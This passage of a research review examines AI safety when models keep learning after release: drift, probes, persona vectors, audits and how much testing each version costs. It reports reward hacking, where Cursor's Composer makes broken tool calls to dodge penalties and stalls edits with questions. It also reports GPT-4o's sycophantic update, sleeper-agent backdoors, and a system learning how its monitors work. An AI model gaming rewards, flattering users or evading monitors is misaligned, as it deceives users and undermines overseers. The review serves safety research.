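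Daily character training could serve the same purpose as penalizing departures from the tested model, as long as the target character stays fixed. The post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests a protocol like the one by Jackson and colleagues. But Cursor's account of retraining Composer describes learning from users' reactions and mentions no character training, so it is not evidence that the idea works.

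The most relevant experiments gave different results. Ten refusals repaired a Llama model that an attack had broken, while a round of safety training recovered only about three points for the model that had trained itself with Absolute-Zero. The experiments differ in many ways, but an attack that flips one behaviour may be easier to undo than a long series of small changes. If so, frequent small corrections would be better than an occasional large one.

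Reflection could also pull a system back, or push it further away. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a later post in the same series, proposes testing this by asking a model to suggest changes to a written list of principles, then giving the revised list to a new copy, and repeating until a copy declines to change anything. Researchers could also train the model on its own reasoning about the principles and see whether it becomes more stable. Comparing the size of the revisions from round to round would give a direct estimate of k for reflection. If the revisions shrank, the list would be settling, though researchers would still have to check how far it had moved from the original.

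### When the standard changes

All these corrections assume that the earlier behaviour is still the right one. Chen and colleagues point out that the target of alignment also changes with regulations, cultural norms and known failures. They distinguish alignment forgetting, in which a model stops following a norm that still applies, from alignment conflict, in which two current norms are incompatible. Most existing methods address only forgetting.

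A system can therefore score worse either because it has changed or because the rules have. Suppose a firm let its coding assistant send error logs to an outside service, then banned this after a data leak. An assistant that hadn't changed would now break the rules, and restoring the tested model would not help.

Evaluators can separate the two by keeping the old standard as well as the new one. Let S(system, standard) be a score. The total change is then

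S(new, new) − S(old, old) = [S(new, old) − S(old, old)] + [S(new, new) − S(new, old)]

The first bracket measures drift, because it compares the two systems on the same standard. The second measures the change in the standard. If the tested model scored 95 on last year's rules, and today's system scores 93 on last year's rules and 80 on this year's, then 2 of the 15 lost points come from drift and 13 from the change in rules. More rehearsal would address the 2 points but might make the 13 harder to fix, because it would hold the assistant to the old rule about logs.

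This calculation requires an old standard that people can still apply. If the standard is a judge model that the developer has since updated, or a group of human raters whose habits have shifted, evaluators would need a saved copy of the judge or a set of old answers to rate again. Otherwise they would mistake a change in the judge or the raters for a change in the system.

### Users as the source of correction

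A company that retrains its model on users' reactions gets a correction signal that follows the current standard, even if no one writes that standard down. Jackson and colleagues argue that training on these reactions also exposes cheating. A model that cheats in a simulated environment gets a higher score, but real users who need working code complain, so each attempt to cheat "becomes a bug report".

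Two examples come from Cursor's Composer model. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the edits Composer made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Nothing in the reward reversed this incentive, and Cursor says the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if left alone.

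That second case is one of the few records of drift in a deployed product over many updates. In the drift model's terms, it was a steady bias with no restoring force. Cursor's staff caught it because they were charting the editing rate, and they stopped it by changing the reward. The account comes from the company and covers only the problems it found.

Users aren't always good at correcting a model's faults, because they may like them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more likely to flatter and agree with people, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. It said in May that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

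The model had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and went ahead with the release. The ratings, which might have corrected the drift, helped cause it. Jackson and colleagues' argument holds for faults that annoy users, such as code that doesn't run. To catch the flattery, OpenAI had to rely on complaints from people who noticed and disliked it, and it then restored the previous version.

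## Which research methods still work when the model keeps changing?

Training on human preferences is the best precedent for the methods argument. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues asked people which of two short clips showed better behaviour, and used the answers to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues used the same basic procedure to train language models to follow instructions, and it became a standard step in building chat models. Chan groups both papers in one family of techniques. The procedure worked on both simulated robots and chatbots, even though researchers could infer little about a chatbot from what they knew about a particular simulated robot.

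In each case, though, the model stopped changing once training ended. Chan says this kind of training is too expensive to repeat. That may be true of a separate model for every customer, but Cursor repeats it for one shared model.

The reward model, which scores answers during this training, is another weak point. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (Henry, 2026) points out that developers test it before training starts, on answers unlike those the language model will write later. The scores become less reliable as the language model changes, and the earlier test can't reveal this. If a system learned for months, its developers would have to keep asking people to compare its new answers.

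Other safety work also benefits from being the final change before release, which *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls the "last-mover advantage". That advantage disappears if the system keeps learning in use, though how much this matters depends on the method.

| Method | What researchers do | What they assume stays the same | What they redo after an update |
|---|---|---|---|
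| Behavioural auditing | Put a model through many invented situations and score its behaviour | The weights and the notes in the input | The audit |
| Probes and persona vectors | Find a direction in the model's internal activity that goes with some property, and measure along it | Roughly where the activity represents that property | A check of accuracy, and sometimes the calibration |
| Sparse autoencoders | Train a second network that splits the activity into readable features | The features and their meanings | A check of the features, and sometimes the training |
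| Model organisms | Build a model with a known fault, to see whether a method finds it | The likeness between this model and the real system | The planted fault, in a copy of the changed system |
| Character training | Train a model towards stable traits | The traits, because no later training opposes them | Some of the training |
| Pretraining data filtering | Remove dangerous material before the first stage of training | The model's ignorance of that material | Filtering, but now of everything the system learns from |

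Oversight protocols, in which people or other models check a system's work, get harder to design when the system can learn from the checks.

### Auditing a system that remembers

Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates behavioural auditing. It can put a model through thousands of scenarios to look for misbehaviour. Developers can run the same audit on any later version, so the method still works, but each result may not apply for long. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical assistant, CodeBot, that passes its evaluation and then learns from security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons. After six months it knows more about attacking software than it did when it was tested, though nobody intended that.

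Memory makes the audit harder to set up as well as to repeat. Auditors could fill a notes file with invented entries, but a real file records events that lead to one another over months. A note about a refund may matter only because of a complaint, a rating and a second refund that followed. Mallen doubts that auditors could reproduce such chains before release. Auditors could instead audit copies of the system at intervals during use, which costs more, or audit it without any memory and hope that the results still apply.

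Chan adds that a system tested repeatedly may adapt to the tests, especially if it learns from its test results. An auditor can avoid some of this by testing a copy and then discarding it, so that the deployed system never learns from the session.

She also suggests metamorphic testing, which checks that a system's answer stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. A self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even if the laws have changed since its release. Similarly, testers could check that the coding assistant applies a rule about error logs the same way in two projects, without knowing the firm's current rule. This helps when the standard changes, but a system that is wrong in the same way every time would pass.

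### Probes that outlast a round of training

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. For an input with activity x, it computes

score = w · x + b

where researchers choose the weights w and the offset b so that, for example, harmful requests score high and harmless ones score low. Chan lists probes and classifiers that run during use among the methods that might still work, since they do their job after release. She adds that researchers hadn't yet applied her suggestions to systems that keep learning, and that they probably wouldn't be enough.

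*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested whether a probe still works after its model has trained further. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four pretrained models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to a chat model and a reasoning model built from each. The reasoning models had trained on 800,000 examples made with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

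The probes worked about as well on the successors as before, even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°. Tsatsos measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one. The AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the main test set, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on 2,474 prompts from other sources.

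Geometry explains part of this. Suppose safe and unsafe prompts are 10 units apart along the probe's direction. If the line between them rotates by 30°, the gap along the probe's direction is still 10 × cos 30° ≈ 8.7 units, which is usually enough to separate them. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the rotation alone.

From the start, however, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that only sounded harmful, so they partly detect the appearance of harm. They would probably raise many false alarms at a security firm even if the model had barely changed.

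The direction that represents a concept inside a model may shift once during post-training and then stay almost fixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that find the direction for recognising a test. In two sizes of the open model Olmo, the directions after three stages of post-training were nearly identical, with a cosine of at least 0.998 (1 means the same direction). They were about 44° and 34° away from the directions in the pretrained models. Anthropic's researchers have used internal directions to suppress test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. If these directions also stay almost fixed when a model learns in use, a developer might be able to keep using the same one.

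How well a probe carries over also seems to depend on which activity it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes probes for information about who wrote a text. They carried over well between pretrained and post-trained models when they read the activity at the text itself. When they read activity at the point where the model forms its answer, they carried over only partly, and hardly at all for one model and type of text. So as a system changes, a monitor of what it has understood may keep working longer than a monitor of what it is about to do. This fits the experiments in which a model still recognized harmful requests after it had stopped refusing them.

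### Persona vectors

Persona vectors apply the same idea to character. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 as directions in a model's activity that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy. To find one, researchers write prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that suppress it, and collect the model's answers to both. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and only clear examples count. The vector is then

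v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

where h̄⁺ is the average activity, at one layer, during answers that show the trait, and h̄⁻ is the average during the opposite answers. Asked about a lost wallet full of cash, a model that shows the evil trait might advise keeping the money and returning the wallet empty.

Researchers can use the vector to measure a model and to change it. If fine-tuning moves the average activity from h̄₀ to h̄₁, the shift towards the trait is

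s = (h̄₁ − h̄₀) · v / ‖v‖

Steering a model with the vector for a trait makes it show more or less of that trait. Chen and colleagues used these vectors to monitor and predict how fine-tuning would shift a model's persona, and to limit the shift. Developers can also use them to filter out training data that would push a model towards a bad trait. This is good evidence that research methods can carry over to models that keep changing, because researchers can find a vector first and still use it after training has changed the model.

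Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) show in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* how long a persona vector can remain usable as a model trains. They extracted vectors for four traits from an open model, OLMo-3-7B, at 17 points in pretraining. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and still changed the chat model's behaviour after three stages of post-training. The earliest vectors were more than 70° away from the final pretrained ones (a cosine of about 0.3), so a vector can work without closely matching the final one. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave qualitatively similar results.

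Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of monitoring in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. Before fine-tuning, they extracted seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every 10 training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and recorded its movement along each direction. A statistical model fitted on other fine-tuning runs used the seven measurements to predict the rate of misaligned answers, and raised an alarm if the prediction passed 6%.

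On three datasets that were not used to fit the statistical model, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous versions (about 4 of 217) and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones (about 5 of 251). In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm by the time the misalignment appeared.

Keeping the monitor accurate over months could be harder. In two of the four models, harmless maths training moved the activity in the same main direction as bad medical advice, though not as far. If a monitor measured only the distance along that direction, a long period of harmless learning might therefore look like a short period of harmful learning. Measuring all seven traits separates some such cases. Two runs of one model had moved equally far, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. Nghiem and colleagues warn that longer training or a different update method may require recalibration.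 They trained mostly through low-rank adapters. When they updated all the weights, the distance stopped growing within 10 steps, so it no longer tracked how misaligned the model had become.

A shift along an old direction can also mean that the model now represents the trait differently. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) avoids this problem in one measurement by having the original model read both its own answers and the fine-tuned model's, and measuring only the original's activity. Answers from one fine-tuned version had moved 2.4 standard deviations towards impoliteness and 1.5 towards evil. Because the reader never changes, a developer could keep using the tested model as the reader for years. This method can detect only what appears in the answers, so it would miss a motive the system didn't express.

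Two further studies concern forecasting what training will do. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often a fine-tuned model shows a persona on the topics it trained on and on other topics. When training updated the whole model, the two rates often followed a straight line after a standard transformation:

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) = a + c · Φ⁻¹(rate on trained topics)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For example, if the intercept a is −1 and the slope c is 0.8, a model that shows the persona 50% of the time at work would show it 16% of the time elsewhere, and 84% at work would correspond to 42% elsewhere. A developer could then estimate hidden effects from visible ones. But the slope was steeper when training changed only the earlier layers, so a line fitted to one way of updating the model may not hold for another.

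Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, similarly found that facts a simple probe can read before fine-tuning best support further learning, with a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 within each model. Nobody has shown the same for values, but this is the kind of forecast the learning-rule argument needs.

### Autoencoders and planted faults

Sparse autoencoders carry over less reliably than probes because they have to describe everything in a layer's activity, while a probe needs only one direction to stay roughly in place. Tsatsos cites two tests. In the first, an autoencoder trained on the pretrained Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's ability to predict text, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat version itself, but the transferred autoencoder worked poorly for a small Gemma model. In the second, across three families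 of models, autoencoders trained on pretrained models reconstructed the chat models' activity 7% to 8% worse. The old features still mattered but activated in different patterns.

That second result is a problem for safety tools. Peng and colleagues, for example, protected refusals by holding certain features near their original values. If a feature's meaning changed during months of learning, the constraint would protect the wrong thing while the number the developer monitored still looked fine. Retraining the autoencoder solves this for a single model, but someone then has to reinterpret the features. The monitor by Nghiem and colleagues also outperformed one built on autoencoder features, so the simpler tool may be the better choice.

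A result from model organisms supports the starting-point argument. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied "sleeper agents", models that researchers train to behave normally until a trigger appears. They found a direction in the models' activations that showed when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The same direction worked for agents with different hidden goals if they came from the same pretrained model, but it did not carry over to agents from a different one. A detector built on copies of a model should therefore be more useful for that model's later versions than one built on a competitor's model.

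Researchers would need a separate test to find out whether the detector still works after the descendant has been learning for months. They could plant a fault in a system, let the system do ordinary work, and run the detector at intervals. They would also have to check whether the fault was still there, because if learning had removed it, a detector that found nothing would be correct.

### Training that no longer comes last

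Character training can be repeated, and one proposal is to repeat it daily. Persona vectors from OLMo-3 suggest why repetition may be necessary. Post-training reduced the model's evil and sycophantic traits, mainly during preference training, but vectors from early pretraining could still bring out both traits afterwards. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates the persona and post-training only adjusts its strength. If so, later learning could strengthen an unwanted persona again without having to create it.

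Learning during use could also make character training more effective. If a system misbehaved in an unforeseen situation, its developer could immediately retrain it on that situation, which might work better than adding another instruction to its prompt. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists this as a possible benefit but warns that a method that teaches skills well won't necessarily teach values well.

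Pretraining data filtering loses the most effectiveness when a model keeps learning. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that it was the strongest defence against people who fine-tune a model to make it dangerous. A model that has never read about a dangerous technique is harder to corrupt than one that has only learned not to discuss it. But a system that keeps learning could study the missing material for weeks, whereas a fixed model can absorb only a limited amount from its context window. The system could also learn how its own monitors work, information that developers might have tried to keep out of its training data. Filtering would still help shape a model's tendencies early on.

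A developer could instead filter what the system learns from. The filter can inspect what an agent has kept in text memory, but when the system learns through weight updates, the filter can check only the incoming data. In that case, the developer could still switch off learning for any exchange that a monitor rejects.

### What it costs to test every version

Even a method that works perfectly has to run often enough. Suppose a developer wants to notice if a particular failure rises from 1% of runs to 2%. The number of runs needed for each version is about

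n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.01 and p₂ is 0.02. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The result is 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 runs. The table multiplies this by the number of versions, including a scenario from Chan's talk in which every Fortune 500 company has a model that updates every minute.

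| System | Versions a year | Test runs a year |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model, updated daily | 365 | 840,000 |
| A copy for each of 10,000 firms, updated daily | 3.65 million | 8.4 billion |
| A copy for each of 500 companies, updated every minute | 263 million | 600 billion |

If a run cost 10 cents, the tests in the first row would cost about $84,000 a year, which a large developer could afford, and those in the second row would cost about $840 million. Both figures cover only one kind of failure. Daily tests at the 5% level would also raise about 18 false alarms a year for a system that hadn't changed, and about 500 a day across 10,000 unchanged copies.

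Comparing each version with the previous one would miss slow changes. To detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 1.1%, a developer would need about 163,000 runs of each version. Comparing each version with the tested model takes fewer runs, because the changes have had time to add up. If the developer has already measured the tested model's failure rate very precisely, about 1,000 runs of the new version are enough to detect a doubling from 1% to 2%.

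Testing a sample of copies would give a good estimate of the average failure rate, but would probably miss one bad copy among ten thousand. Probes could help decide which copies to test. The monitor by Nghiem and colleagues needs 115 prompts per version, a twentieth of 2,300, and the model doesn't have to write any answers. They propose it as a warning that triggers a full evaluation. It is meant to detect much larger changes than a rise from 1% to 2%, though, so it can't replace full evaluations.

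### When the measurers change too

All these comparisons assume that a score means the same thing each time. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) checked this at a firm whose AI agent conducts video job interviews. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews between March and August 2026. From May, a second reviewer scored about half of each batch, and his scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below the first reviewer's on the same batches.

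The agent did not seem to improve in the raw scores. After Zhang and Esposito adjusted for how strict each reviewer was, it had improved by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period. Between early May and August, the adjusted score rose by 0.48, while the stricter reviewer's arrival lowered the raw average by 0.34. They could separate the agent's improvement from the change in reviewers only because both reviewers had scored the same batches and the first reviewer had worked throughout.

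Zhang and Esposito treat a new version of a judge model as a new reviewer, so automated audits need the same overlap whenever the judge changes.

They also estimated how long an evaluation stays informative. After about five weeks, the agent could have changed by as much as it did after the firm's biggest software release. They call this estimate imprecise, and it comes from a working paper about one firm whose engineers were changing the agent, not from a system that learned by itself. Their formula for how often to test is more general. When sampling error is small, the best interval is

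h = √(2c / κq)

where c is the cost of a test, q is how fast the system drifts, and κ is how much the firm loses by being uncertain. If drift becomes four times as fast, the firm should test twice as often.

### Evaluating the path instead of the version

To avoid testing every version, Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study how a system could change as it learns. Before release, evaluators would run many copies of the system through long simulated histories in a sandbox, with simulated users who react to what each copy does. Some histories would simulate ordinary use and others attacks. At intervals, the evaluators would pause the learning, run the usual tests and record how each copy had changed. They would then use these records to train a monitor that forecasts a deployed system's behaviour from its current state and upcoming inputs.

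The first step resembles the experiment Belrose proposed, and it can use existing benchmarks and red-teaming as its tests. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a small example of the second step, a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up in its context.

They give two reasons why this could fail. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially, as they do in weather. Suppose evaluators know a system's state to within 0.001, on a scale where 1 means a completely different system, and any difference doubles every 20 updates. Their forecast would be worthless after about 200 updates. Measuring the state ten times as precisely would extend the forecast by only about 66 updates.

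The other reason is that a system may have several stable patterns of behaviour, and the sandbox may show only some of them. If one history in 1,000 leads to a bad pattern, a test of 100 simulated histories would miss it about 90% of the time. Yet if 10,000 firms each used one assistant, about ten of the assistants would develop the bad pattern. Evaluators would need about 3,000 histories for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and an attacker could search for it deliberately. A single example would prove that either problem exists, but no number of good results can rule it out.

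Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that only experiments can settle whether chaos is unavoidable in general-purpose systems, as critics could claim. They say these experiments should start now, on systems that learn through context and notes. Critics could also claim that today's output filters are enough, but the researchers think filters would miss new kinds of behaviour or catch them too late.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also want developers to choose designs that evaluators can predict. One option is an update rule that brings similar systems closer together instead of driving them apart, as the drift model does when k is between 0 and 1. Another is to limit a system's experience to what the forecasts can handle. A developer could also add a circuit breaker that pauses or reverses learning when the monitor's confidence falls. These measures are voluntary, and they expect market pressure to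 persuade only some developers, so regulation will probably be needed for the others.
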